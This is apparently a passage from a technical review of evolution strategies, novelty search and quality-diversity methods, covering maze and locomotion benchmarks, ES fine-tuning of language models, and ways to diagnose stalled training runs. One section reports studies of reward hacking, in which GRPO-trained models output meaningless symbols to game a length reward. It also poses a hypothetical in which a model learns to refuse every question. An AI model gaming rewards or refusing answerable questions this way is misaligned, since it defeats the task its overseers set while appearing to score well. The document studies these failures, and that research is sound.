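Such and colleagues ran ES only with the reward, and it did significantly worse than the reward-driven genetic algorithm. Two of its ten runs reached Trap 2, while the other eight stopped earlier, near a narrow corridor. Such and colleagues think this happened because ES maximises the average return of its perturbed networks, too many of which hit the corridor walls, rather than because of deception. This resembles the Narrowing Path landscape, where ES stops once the good region becomes narrower than the spread of its samples.

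By a rough calculation, a rare success has far more influence in the genetic algorithm than in ES. Suppose one network in 1,000 gets through the corridor and scores higher than those that don't. Of 20,000 networks, 20 get through, and they make up a third of the genetic algorithm's 61 parents. The maze is deterministic, so an unaltered copy of any of the 20 would get through again. In a ranked ES update of the same size, those 20 networks supply only about 0.2 per cent of the total weight.

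Novelty might not get ES through a corridor like this either, because NS-ES also averages its score over the cloud. The archive would at least gradually make the area in front of the corridor less rewarding. Such and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Keeping the best policy in every region

In both studies, a person chose the robot's final position as the behaviour descriptor. That choice is easy when the task is to reach a place, but choosing a good descriptor is much harder for tasks such as handling objects. The same difficulty affects MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity algorithm that Colas and colleagues combined with ES.

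In a maze, MAP-Elites can use the squares of a grid as its cells and keep the best policy that ends in each one. A robot that ends far from the goal then competes only with others that end in the same cell, not with one in a dead end next to the goal, so its descendants can continue along the longer route. If the descriptor puts both robots in the same cell, they compete with each other. The standard version of MAP-Elites mutates randomly chosen policies instead of improving them with ES.

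### How AURORA learns a descriptor

Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, tested whether a program could learn the descriptor from sensor data. They used AURORA, an existing quality-diversity algorithm, and added two features of their own. The basic algorithm works as follows:

1. Run a batch of policies and record what their sensors measure over time. In the smaller maze, this gives five readings at each of 50 moments.
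2. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each recording into ten numbers and then tries to reconstruct the recording from them. These ten numbers become the behaviour descriptor.
3. Mutate randomly chosen policies from an archive of up to 1,024, run the new ones and compute their descriptors.
4. Decide which policies to keep according to their returns and how far apart their descriptors are.
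5. Retrain the autoencoder from time to time, at growing intervals, and recompute every descriptor in the archive.

The rule in step 4 follows an earlier method, dominated novelty search. *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (Faldor, Lange and Cully, 2025) defines that method's score as a policy's average distance from its nearest neighbours among policies with higher returns. A poor policy can therefore survive if no better policy behaves similarly.

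Early in a run, most policies behave badly in similar ways. The autoencoder learns to distinguish these failures and may then squeeze later, more useful behaviours into a small part of its ten-dimensional space. To counter this, Coiffard and colleagues added extinction events. Every 50 rounds, the algorithm deletes all of the archive except a random 5 per cent and the policy with the highest return. With 512 new policies per round, a run of one million evaluations includes about 39 extinctions, and the archive can refill within two rounds after each one.

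Deleting the archive also deletes the record of where the search has been. Lehman and Stanley's results suggest that a search can work without some of this record. When they limited their archive to the 250 most recent entries, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, in about as many evaluations as without the limit.

The second addition replaces the autoencoder's aim of reconstructing the recordings. For each policy a, the program takes two others from the archive and labels the one with the closer return p and the other n. It then trains the network so that

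d(a, p) + m < d(a, n)

where d is the distance between two descriptors and m is a minimum margin. Policies with similar returns therefore move together. The version with both additions is AURORA-XCon.

### Scores with learned and hand-made descriptors

The experiments covered two mazes and two running tasks, with 20 random seeds per method. In Kheperax, a network with only 30 parameters controls a small wheeled robot in a flat maze. AntMaze uses a four-legged robot, and the running tasks are HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker. The networks for these three tasks have about 19,000 to 20,000 parameters.

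The table gives the median best score. In the mazes, the score is minus the final distance to the goal, so 0 is the maximum. For MAP-Elites, the researchers chose final position as the descriptor in the mazes and foot contact in the running tasks.

| Method | Kheperax | AntMaze | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, reward only | −12.11 | −15.82 | 4,722 | 1,345 |
| TD3 | not run | −15.87 | 5,037 | 3,275 |
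| JEDi | −11.94 | −11.21 | 4,977 | 1,226 |
| MAP-Elites | 0 | −3.83 | 6,713 | 3,809 |
| AURORA | 0 | −4.52 | 6,531 | 2,532 |
| AURORA-XCon | 0 | −3.16 | 6,951 | 5,115 |

The last three methods also used gradients from TD3 to improve some of their policies on every task except Kheperax. JEDi uses a statistical model to predict which behaviours will score well and directs several ES searches towards them. It uses hand-made descriptors.

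AURORA-XCon scored significantly higher than MAP-Elites on both running tasks, by 34 per cent on Walker. The learned descriptor alone does not explain this, because basic AURORA had a lower median than MAP-Elites on all three larger tasks. Training the descriptor to group policies by return significantly improved AURORA on both running tasks but slowed it down in Kheperax. Extinctions helped in the mazes but made no significant difference to running.

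The hand-made descriptor was still better in Kheperax. All three diversity methods solved the maze, but AURORA needed 1.5 times as many evaluations as MAP-Elites, and AURORA-XCon needed three times as many.

Final position is very informative in a maze, however, and hand-made descriptors without it did worse. MAP-Elites solved Kheperax within 200,000 evaluations when it used final position. It needed about 900,000 with the average readings of the robot's three laser rangefinders, and was ineffective with the share of time each bumper touched a wall. AURORA solved the maze within 500,000 evaluations without being given the position. It probably did better than MAP-Elites with laser averages partly because its recordings preserve the order of the readings.

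### Sharing discoveries between mazes

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, kept final position as the descriptor but searched two related mazes at once. They ran several CMA-ES searches per maze, so they tested novelty search with a form of ES.

The first is transfer. The program runs some policies proposed for one maze in the other, and does so more often when they add new behaviours to that maze's archive. The second is repulsion, which moves each proposed policy away from the parameters that the searches have recently explored. For each parameter and each maze, the shift is

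η · s · exp(−δ²/2) · sign(δ)

where s is the standard deviation of that parameter among the maze's recent archive entries, δ is the policy's distance from their mean in units of s, and η sets the strength. The program adds up the shifts for both mazes.

The reasoning behind this assumes, for simplicity, that a search draws at random from M regions, N of which contain a behaviour required for the task. Finding all N takes M(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) draws on average. With M = 1,000 and N = 100, two separate searches take about 10,400 draws in total. If both tasks require the same behaviours, each search can cover half the regions and pass on what it finds. The total then falls to about 4,600, even if each transfer counts as a draw.

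Liu and colleagues tested each method on three pairs of mazes that differed in their starting points, goals or layouts. They ran each method ten times on each of the six mazes in the Kheperax simulator, which gave 60 results per method.

| Method | Reached the goal, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Novelty search, each maze separately | 30 |
| MAP-Elites | 7 |
| CMA-ME, a version of MAP-Elites that uses CMA-ES | 6 |
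| Novelty search with transfer | 44 |
| With transfer and repulsion | 58 |
| With repulsion and adaptive transfer | 59 |

Repulsion may help even if the other maze contributes nothing, because the formula also pushes a policy away from the recent entries of its own maze, which spreads out the search. Running novelty search on a single maze with repulsion would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

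MAP-Elites scored low, although it solved a maze in the same simulator in Coiffard and colleagues' experiments. The start and goal positions differed in at least some of the mazes, and the settings probably did too, so its 7 successes are weak evidence that novelty search is better than MAP-Elites in mazes generally.

Liu and colleagues also compared NSRA-ES with a version of their method that combines novelty and reward. The tasks were Hopper with two strengths of gravity and Walker2d with two levels of friction. Over ten runs, their full method improved fastest on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, it came slightly behind its variant with a fixed transfer rate.

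### Diversity without a reward for it

People designed all these methods to preserve diversity. Faldor and colleagues instead trained a small transformer, a type of neural network, to decide which policies a genetic algorithm keeps. The transformer compares each policy's return and descriptor with those of the rest of the population.

They trained the rule on 22 mathematical test functions with between 2 and 12 parameters. They trained one version only to maximise the genetic algorithm's highest score, with no reward for diversity. On Walker2d, which was not part of the training, this version still kept a population about 40 per cent as diverse as that of MAP-Elites, compared with less than 10 per cent for an ordinary genetic algorithm.

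When the researchers replaced the descriptors with random numbers, scores fell to about the level of the ordinary genetic algorithm. The rule therefore needed meaningful descriptors to gain an advantage. The size of that advantage is unclear, because the paper reports a significant lead over the ordinary algorithm in this comparison but not when all the robot tasks are combined.

### When novelty is easy to find but useless

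Lehman and Stanley raise the objection that their own method, novelty search, may wander among useless behaviours if there are endless ways to behave. They tested this by removing two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that the robot could leave and keep finding new positions outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting by reward also did poorly, solving it in 2.

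A descriptor with many numbers did not cause the same trouble. In the enclosed maze, they recorded the robot's position up to 200 times per episode, which gives 400 numbers, and found no significant loss of performance. They suggest that NEAT helps because its small early networks produce simple behaviours before complicated ones. OpenAI-ES trains a network of fixed size, so it may perform less well with such a descriptor.

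A behaviour descriptor does not have to be precise. Lehman and Stanley laid grids over the maze and treated all positions within a square as identical. They tried 24 grids, the coarsest with four squares, and 956 of 960 runs solved the maze within 500,000 evaluations. Search with the slowest grid, which had 16 squares, took about three times as long as search with exact positions.

Treating distant places as the same did hurt novelty search. It succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs when the researchers used the reward as the descriptor. A robot in a dead end and another on the correct route can be equally far from the goal, so the second no longer counts as new. AURORA-XCon's training has a similar side effect because it draws together policies with similar returns, which may be why AURORA-XCon was slower than AURORA in Kheperax.

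The objection therefore holds when useless novelty is easy to produce, as it is in the space outside the open maze, or when the descriptor does not capture the steps that lead to the goal. A large number of possible descriptors does not by itself make novelty search fail.

### Which results apply to evolution strategies

| Experiment | What searched for the policies | Behaviour descriptor |
|---|---|---|
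| Lehman and Stanley | Genetic algorithm | Hand-made |
| Such and colleagues, with novelty | Genetic algorithm | Hand-made |
| Such and colleagues, ES | ES, reward only | None |
| Coiffard and colleagues, AURORA | Genetic algorithm, with TD3 on three tasks | Learned |
| Coiffard and colleagues, JEDi | ES | Hand-made |
| Liu and colleagues, novelty search | CMA-ES | Hand-made |
| Faldor and colleagues | Genetic algorithm, with a selection rule tuned by ES | Hand-made |

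The evidence for using novelty with ES in mazes comes from the results of Liu and colleagues and from the experiments of Colas and colleagues, in which the Ant escaped its maze. JEDi shows that combining ES with a diversity method is not always enough, since its runs in Kheperax either found the goal quickly or stayed stuck permanently.

None of these experiments combines ES with a learned descriptor. NS-ES could use one without changing its formula, since it needs only a distance between behaviours. But retraining the autoencoder changes all the distances at once, which could reverse the direction in which novelty increases. AURORA can then continue from its whole archive of policies, whereas ES with a single centre might return to behaviours it has already explored. Running ME-ES on the Ant maze with AURORA's descriptor in place of final position would test whether this matters.

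## Fine-tuning language models with evolution strategies

Most of the robots and game players in the earlier sections began with random weights, and the search often settled on the first behavior that earned any reward. A language model begins fine-tuning with weights that already produce sensible answers, but the search might still settle on degenerate ones if it can reach them from those weights and they are rewarded.

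### Thirty copies of a model with billions of weights

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, an answer is an episode, and the return is the score from a program that checks the answer.

Qiu and colleagues perturb all the weights at once, with N = 30 copies per update and a noise width of σ = 0.001. The copies use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so their scores differ only because their weights differ. The program standardises the 30 rewards instead of ranking them, as in the Mountain Car experiments, and uses the results Zᵢ as weights:

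θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

Here α is 0.0005 and includes the usual factor 1/σ. To save memory, the program adds each perturbation one layer at a time and subtracts it after the test.

In a model with d = 7 billion weights, even a σ as small as 0.001 puts a perturbed copy at a distance of about σ√d, or 84 units, from the unperturbed weights.

Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. They compared ES with PPO and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and makes the tokens of the better-than-average answers more probable. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on two of the models, with the same ES program but a different implementation of GRPO, in *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead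 to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the published version of *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, Qiu | ES, Qiu | GRPO, Abdi | ES, Abdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 | not run | not run |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 37.6 | 15.2 |
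| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 54.2 | 66.8 | not run | not run |

ES clearly learns the task, even when it starts from a model that solves one puzzle in a thousand. Its lead over GRPO is less certain, because the lead disappeared when another group ran GRPO. Qiu and colleagues' 2026 ICML poster adds several mathematics benchmarks, on which they describe ES as competitive with strong reinforcement-learning baselines.

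### Cheaper perturbations

Sarkar and colleagues reduce the cost of each trial by changing the form of the noise. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, their method, EGGROLL, draws two thin matrices A and B with r columns each and uses

E = (1/√r) · ABᵀ

as the perturbation. With r = 1 and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The computer can then run many perturbed copies together while sharing most of the arithmetic, which makes training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations.

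Each perturbation has a very restricted form, but the update sums many of them and can change the matrix in any direction. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that rank-one noise raises the sampling variance by only 0.098 per cent at a width of 4,096, if the reward is nearly linear around the current weights. They also proved that the method recovers the exact gradient on average when the reward surface is quadratic, so rank-one noise would not change where the search settles on such a surface.

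### A reward that nonsense can earn

The claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend, rests on a separate experiment by Qiu and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give shorter answers. The reward was

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

with length counted in characters. Nothing in this formula checks whether the answer is right. There were only two training prompts, a sum whose answer is "8" and a question about penguins whose answer is "No". Any single character earns full marks on the first.

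Both methods generated 30 answers per prompt at each of 1,000 updates, and the researchers ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the models on eight other short questions. For GRPO they tried a range of penalties on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. ES had no such penalty. The published rewards are positive, so they must have been calculated with a rescaled version of the formula.

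| Method and setting | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
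| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The averages in the first two rows exclude those runs, so they understate how far GRPO strayed. ES reached similar rewards without producing such strings, and its results varied much less between seeds.

The evidence is thin, however. The two ES settings in the table cover only eight runs. If ES hacked the reward in a quarter of runs, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all eight would be clean.

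The experiment was also an easy test of ES. On the first prompt, "8" and a stray symbol earn the same reward, so a model that learns to answer briefly and correctly scores as well as one that outputs the symbol. A harder test would reward the exploit more than the best honest answer.

### Whether a cloud of models resists an exploit

Qiu and colleagues think ES resisted reward hacking because it maximises the average reward over a group of similar models, whereas GRPO improves a single model. They argue that the models most similar to one that hacks the reward usually score poorly, so their average is low and ES does not settle there.

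For example, suppose an honest model and all its copies score 0.9, while an exploit scores 1.0 in the copies where it still works and 0.5 in the others. The exploit has the higher average only if it works in more than 80 per cent of the copies, so ES would reject a fragile exploit but keep a robust one.

A model that prints the same symbol for every question may well be robust to small changes in its weights, because it doesn't need to read the question or calculate anything. The frozen walkers were stable for much the same reason. The tendency of evolution strategies to settle in robust regions could therefore lead them to nonsense rather than the correct answer, which depends on more of the network. Qiu and colleagues did not report how the hacked GRPO models performed when their weights were perturbed, which would have tested their explanation directly.

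Later measurements also weaken the idea that ES keeps only behaviour that the model shares with its perturbed copies. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles with 30 perturbed copies per update. They scored the unperturbed model and its copies on the same 800 problems. Early in training, some copies beat the unperturbed model. Later, for long stretches, none did, yet the unperturbed model kept improving. By update 500 on Sudoku, the copies typically scored several standard deviations below it.

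This is possible because ES compares the copies with one another. If all of them lose accuracy but some lose less, the difference still indicates a useful direction. In the quadratic approximation that Dailey and colleagues use, the average over the cloud is

J(θ) = R(θ) − (σ²/2) · tr Q

where R(θ) is the reward of the centre and tr Q adds up the downward curvature in all directions. If the curvature is the same everywhere, the second term is a constant and J has exactly the same slope as R. Averaging steers ES away from a fragile behaviour only if the curvature grows on the way there. A centre far better than its neighbours is therefore no obstacle to ES by itself.

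Averaging over perturbed weights might still matter for exploits that abruptly stop working when the weights change. Sarkar and colleagues proved that ES reduces to following the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights, d, grows. For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012. Qiu and colleagues used a σ about 84 times larger, so the theorem does not show that averaging is irrelevant at their settings.

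Greedy decoding offers a simpler explanation. GRPO samples its answers at random, so a symbol with a probability of one in a thousand turns up about once in every 33 updates when each prompt gets 30 answers. If the symbol earns a high reward, GRPO makes it more probable. Under ES, the symbol appears only if a perturbed copy ranks it above every other token. Qiu and colleagues also mention random sampling of tokens as a cause of reward hacking, but their experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of the cloud of perturbed models. Starting ES from a model that GRPO had already trained to print nonsense would separate the two. If ES kept the nonsense, that would suggest that it had originally failed to find the exploit, rather than found it and moved away from it.

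### Where the two methods end up

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared the weights that ES and GRPO produce. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn, with 200 training examples and 100 ES updates per task. After the first task, the ES weights had moved 87 units from the original model and the GRPO weights had moved 1 unit. After the fourth, the distances were 173 and 1.8 units.

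Most of the movement under ES has nothing to do with the task. Standardised weights Zᵢ always have the same overall size, even if the copies' rewards differ only by luck. Each update therefore adds random variation of about α²/N to every weight. After T updates the expected squared distance is

‖θ_T − θ₀‖² ≈ α²Td/N

With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 4 billion weights, the formula gives 86.6 units after 100 updates and 173.2 after 400, almost exactly what Hoy and colleagues measured. A single perturbed copy in their experiment (σ = 0.0015) lies about 95 units from the centre, so 100 updates moved the model no further than one random perturbation.

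The researchers also mixed the final ES and GRPO weights in different proportions. Accuracy on each task stayed close to or above a straight line between the accuracies of the two original models, so at least in these runs ES had not ended in an isolated local optimum that GRPO had avoided.

This is nearly the opposite of a frozen walker. The language model keeps moving, including in directions the reward says nothing about.

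### Conflicting results on forgetting

That drift can damage abilities the training reward does not measure. The studies below disagree on how much.

| Study | Model and training | Change under ES | Change under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown | HellaSwag about 10% below its best | Stable |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn | General knowledge −3.7, following instructions +2.2 | +0.8 and −1.3 |
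| Schweighofer and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown | −5.2 on average with N = 30, +0.3 with N = 256 | No marked loss |
| Ba and colleagues | Three models on school mathematics | −0.5 to +1.5 for a single answer | +0.7 to +2.3 |

Abdi and colleagues tracked one ability the model had before fine-tuning, choosing the plausible continuation of a text, using the HellaSwag benchmark. Accuracy on Countdown levelled off after about 200 updates, but accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling. They attribute the decline to the size of the weight changes, which were about a thousand times larger than under GRPO.

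Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, tracked more abilities and found that some recovered after declining. In one run, the HellaSwag score dropped by 8 points over 300 updates but was back at its original level by the end. GRPO could also cause forgetting. A model trained with it on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, did markedly worse on school mathematics afterward.

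Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found little forgetting even though the weights of their ES models had moved 41 to 44 times as far as those of the GRPO models. When they reset the weights that had changed least to their original values, accuracy on the trained task hardly fell until they had undone most of the changes. They suggest that the forgetting Abdi and colleagues saw came from overfitting to 200 examples.

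Overfitting can't be the whole explanation. Schweighofer and colleagues also trained on 200 examples, and increasing the population from 30 to 128 cut the average loss from 5.2 points to 0.6 with the same data. This fits the distance formula, in which a larger N means less random movement. More updates have the opposite effect. Hoy and colleagues saw much sharper losses on earlier tasks with 300 updates per task than with 100.

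But distance does not fully explain the losses either, because the models of Ba and colleagues moved far from their starting point and lost little of their earlier ability. The training task probably explains part of the difference. Ba and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and Schweighofer and colleagues saw no pronounced average loss after training on it, even with 30 copies. The clearest losses came after training on Countdown, which is less like the general questions used to measure earlier abilities.

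Chance accounts for some of the rest. Over three runs with 30 copies, the HellaSwag score fell by 8.2 points on average with a standard deviation of 9.0, so one run can show a severe loss and another almost none. A random walk would produce this kind of variation and would also explain why some abilities recover and others improve.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards the original model at every update. They report that it protects earlier abilities about as well as using a large population does, with much less compute.

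### Many ways to be right

GRPO can also lead a model to rely on a few lines of reasoning, because over many updates it raises the probability of answers that earned reward. Researchers measure this narrowing with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

In August 2026, Ba and colleagues compared the two methods using roughly equal computation. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on GSM8K and five other tasks. They trained a fourth model on harder mathematics and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives average pass@1 and pass@32 as percentages.

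| Model | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO always scored higher on a single answer, and ES always scored higher over 32 answers. Some of this contrast may be because ES changed the models' behaviour less. Under ES, the 7B model finished almost where it began on both measures. But that can't explain the Llama result, where pass@32 rose by 1.8 points under ES and fell by 1.6 under GRPO.

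*Beyond the Best Guess* extends the comparison to models of up to 32 billion parameters. It reports that ES usually matched reinforcement learning at two samples and outperformed it with more. On GSM8K, given enough samples, the original Qwen2.5 models also outperformed the versions fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, but not those fine-tuned with ES. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the comparison used published models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, so differences in training could account for part of the gap between the two methods.

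Ba and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the advantage. If two models solve a problem with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, and each gives one answer, at least one answer is correct 55 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for two answers from a model with probability 0.3. A varied population of models therefore solves more problems than a uniform one. But ES produces a single final model, which has this benefit only if the update retains it. Ba and colleagues also trained the fourth model with ES followed by GRPO. It scored 52.3 per cent with one answer per problem, close to GRPO alone, and 79.2 per cent with 32 answers.

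### Signs of stagnation

None of these studies describes ES converging to a degenerate solution, but some runs stalled or got worse. The clearest case is Ba and colleagues' test of different population sizes, which trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. With 8 copies of the model per update, the smoothed training reward fell from 0.478 at update 100 to 0.442 at update 300. Over the same period, it fell from 0.502 to 0.494 with 16 copies and rose from 0.509 to 0.529 with 64.

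A local optimum would not explain why the reward falls, or why more copies cure it. The noise in the updates would. In the model that Dailey and colleagues analyse, the expected gain from one update is roughly

α‖g‖² / √(‖g‖² + (σ²/2) · tr Q² + s²/σ²) − (α²/2N) · tr Q

where g is the slope of the reward and s the size of its irregular jumps over very short distances. The first term is progress. The second is the price of moving at random on a curved surface, and it is four times as high with 8 copies as with 32. As the slope flattens, progress shrinks while the price remains, so a search with too few copies can slide back from ground it has already gained.

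The same formula explains why very small noise also slows ES down. If σ is tiny, the term s²/σ² dominates and luck hides the differences between copies. On Sudoku, Dailey and colleagues made much less progress with σ at 0.0001 or 0.00025 than at 0.001, although the smaller noise produced more copies that beat the centre. Ba and colleagues warn that a small σ can trap the search around a local optimum, but slow progress alone does not show that this has happened.

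Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown is the best candidate for a case where ES got stuck in a local optimum. Abdi and colleagues reached 37.6 per cent with GRPO but only 15.2 per cent with ES, so much better weights exist for the same network than the ones ES found. Qiu and colleagues got a similar 16.8 per cent with ES. But Countdown was the only task on which ES took more updates than GRPO to reach its peak, and Abdi and colleagues used the same ES settings for every model and task. ES could have scored lower because it learned slowly or because its settings were badly chosen.

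### Why there are fewer places to freeze

The tasks make a frozen state unlikely. A walker that tried to cross a gap and failed lost 100 points, but a model that tries a puzzle and fails usually scores no worse than one that doesn't try. Each copy of the model also answers hundreds of separate questions, some of them easy, so solving one more raises its score slightly. The fixed course with wide gaps had no such intermediate steps. Since an answer is a single short episode, the model also can't collect reward by waiting.

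The Countdown reward includes a small bonus for format. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, an answer with the right format and the right result earns 1.1 points, which suggests that the bonus is 0.1. A model can earn this bonus without solving the puzzle, but it doesn't have to risk the bonus to attempt a solution, whereas a robot must give up a stable posture to take its first step.

A different scoring rule could recreate the walker's dilemma. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.4 points per attempt, so it scores higher by declining every question than by answering them all. Even if further training could have raised its accuracy above 50 per cent, ES might settle on refusing everything first. Refusing everything is also simple enough that most perturbed models would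 still do it, so averaging over them would offer little protection.

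## How to tell that a run is stuck, and on what

A language model's training score would stop rising if the model settled on refusing every question, if the noise were too small to change any answer, or if refusing really were the best policy under the scoring rule. These cases need different remedies, but their score curves can look the same.

| Cause of a flat score | Test | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
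| Local optimum | Continue training from a better policy with the same settings | The better policy keeps its score, while most perturbed copies of the stuck one score below it |
| Plateau with no signal | Compare the actions and returns of perturbed copies | The actions differ but the returns are equal |
| Returns too noisy to rank | Score the same copies twice | The two sets of scores barely agree until each is an average over many episodes |
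| Noise too wide | Continue from the current parameters with a smaller σ | The score rises |
| Noise too narrow, or weights so large that it has no effect | Compare the copies' actions, then raise σ | The copies act alike until σ is larger |
| Policy too small | Train a network of the same size to imitate a good policy | It fails, while a larger network succeeds |
| Unwanted behaviour is the true optimum | Add up the rewards of both behaviours | The unwanted behaviour earns at least as much as the best attainable attempt |

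A run can have more than one of these problems.

### Watching episodes and comparing seeds

Different behaviours can produce the same score. The frozen walkers scored 18 points, but walkers that got much further and then fell could have scored the same. Watching a few episodes shows which happened.

A plot of final positions can cover thousands of episodes, as it did for the humanoid in the enclosure. In a game where the final position means little, one can instead plot occupancy, the share of time the player spends in each place. If the score is flat and the positions cluster in one spot, the search has probably settled on one behaviour. If the positions keep changing from update to update, the search is more likely drifting on a plateau.

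Plotting every seed separately also helps, because an average can hide two groups of runs. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a grid of 25 squares with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They computed the gradient exactly, which removed sampling noise, but about a quarter of the random starting points still led to the smaller reward. At that rate, an experimenter who ran only five seeds would have a 24 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

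If all seeds fail in the same way, the cause may be a local optimum close to every starting point. But an undersized network or a badly written reward would have the same effect.

### Adding up the rewards

To test the reward, one compares the total reward for the unwanted behaviour over a full episode with the total for the best attempt at the task that a policy can make. Both totals have to include every bonus and penalty used in training.

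Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, give an example with one parameter, so they can draw the whole landscape. A motor has to balance a pendulum upright, and the policy sets the motor's torque to θ times the pendulum's angle. The cost is the squared angle plus w times the squared torque, summed over the episode. The best θ is about −0.1, but there is also a false optimum near 0, where the motor does almost nothing and the pendulum hangs down.

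Raising w, the weight on the effort penalty, brings the two optima closer in reward. If w is large enough, the degenerate optimum could become the better one, and the problem would then be the reward rather than the search. Longer episodes made the local optima more pronounced, so the two optima should be compared at the episode length used in training.

### Whether the returns carry information

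To measure noise in the returns, one can run the same perturbed networks twice with fresh random conditions and correlate the two sets of scores. Let B be the variance of the networks' true average returns, W the variance between episodes of one network, and m the number of episodes behind each score. The expected correlation is

r = B / (B + W/m)

If W is nine times B, r is 0.1 with one episode per score, 0.5 with nine and 0.9 with 81. If r stays near zero no matter how many episodes are added, the networks do not differ in average return. Comparing their actions on a fixed set of observations then shows whether they behave alike or reach the same average return in different ways.

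The number of episodes needed to estimate a mean return varies widely between tasks. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) measured returns around trained policies in 27 environments. The standard deviation was 27 per cent of the mean on Hopper, 100 per cent on Walker2D and 560 per cent on Montezuma's Revenge. Getting the standard error down to 10 per cent of the mean would therefore take about 7, 100 and 3,100 episodes respectively.

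Once the returns are reliable, they can help identify a local optimum. Ahmed and colleagues move a short distance h from θ in a random direction d and then the same distance in the opposite direction. If F₊ and F₋ are the changes in return, then on a smooth surface

F₊ − F₋ ≈ 2h · (slope along d)

F₊ + F₋ ≈ h² · (curvature along d)

Lower returns on both sides of the current policy, in every direction, suggest a local optimum, and no change in any direction suggests a plateau. A gain on one side and an equal loss on the other indicate a slope that the search could still climb. ES with mirrored sampling already measures the return on both sides, so the only extra measurement this test needs is the return of the unperturbed policy.

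The test can miss directions that lead to an improvement if they are rare. Even if none of 512 random directions does, up to about 0.6 per cent of all directions still could. Ahmed and colleagues, who used policies with only hundreds of parameters, warn that random directions are likely to miss something in larger policies.

ES depends on the slope of J, the average return over the cloud. To check this slope, one can draw 10,000 independent perturbations, split them into two halves and compute an update from each. For a network with 2,800 parameters, the cosine of the angle between the two updates would be about 0.64 on a perfectly straight slope and typically within 0.02 of zero at a local optimum or on a plateau. The spread of the returns then distinguishes a local optimum from a plateau.

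### Changing the noise width and the population

A search can be stuck at one noise width σ but not at another, so a stuck run is worth repeating with several values of σ.

Nisioti and colleagues varied the noise width σ on three classic control problems and a set of grid rooms. ES learned with its usual σ of 0.1 and with 0.3. At 0.01 and 0.03, it mostly stayed at the score of an untrained network, and at 1.0 it failed on every task. The learning rate was the same throughout, so changing σ also changed the size of each step relative to the noise.

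Sweeping σ can also rule out a badly chosen σ as the cause. When experiments reversed the order of the actions on Mountain Car and Acrobot, ES froze on one order at every σ at which it learned on either order.

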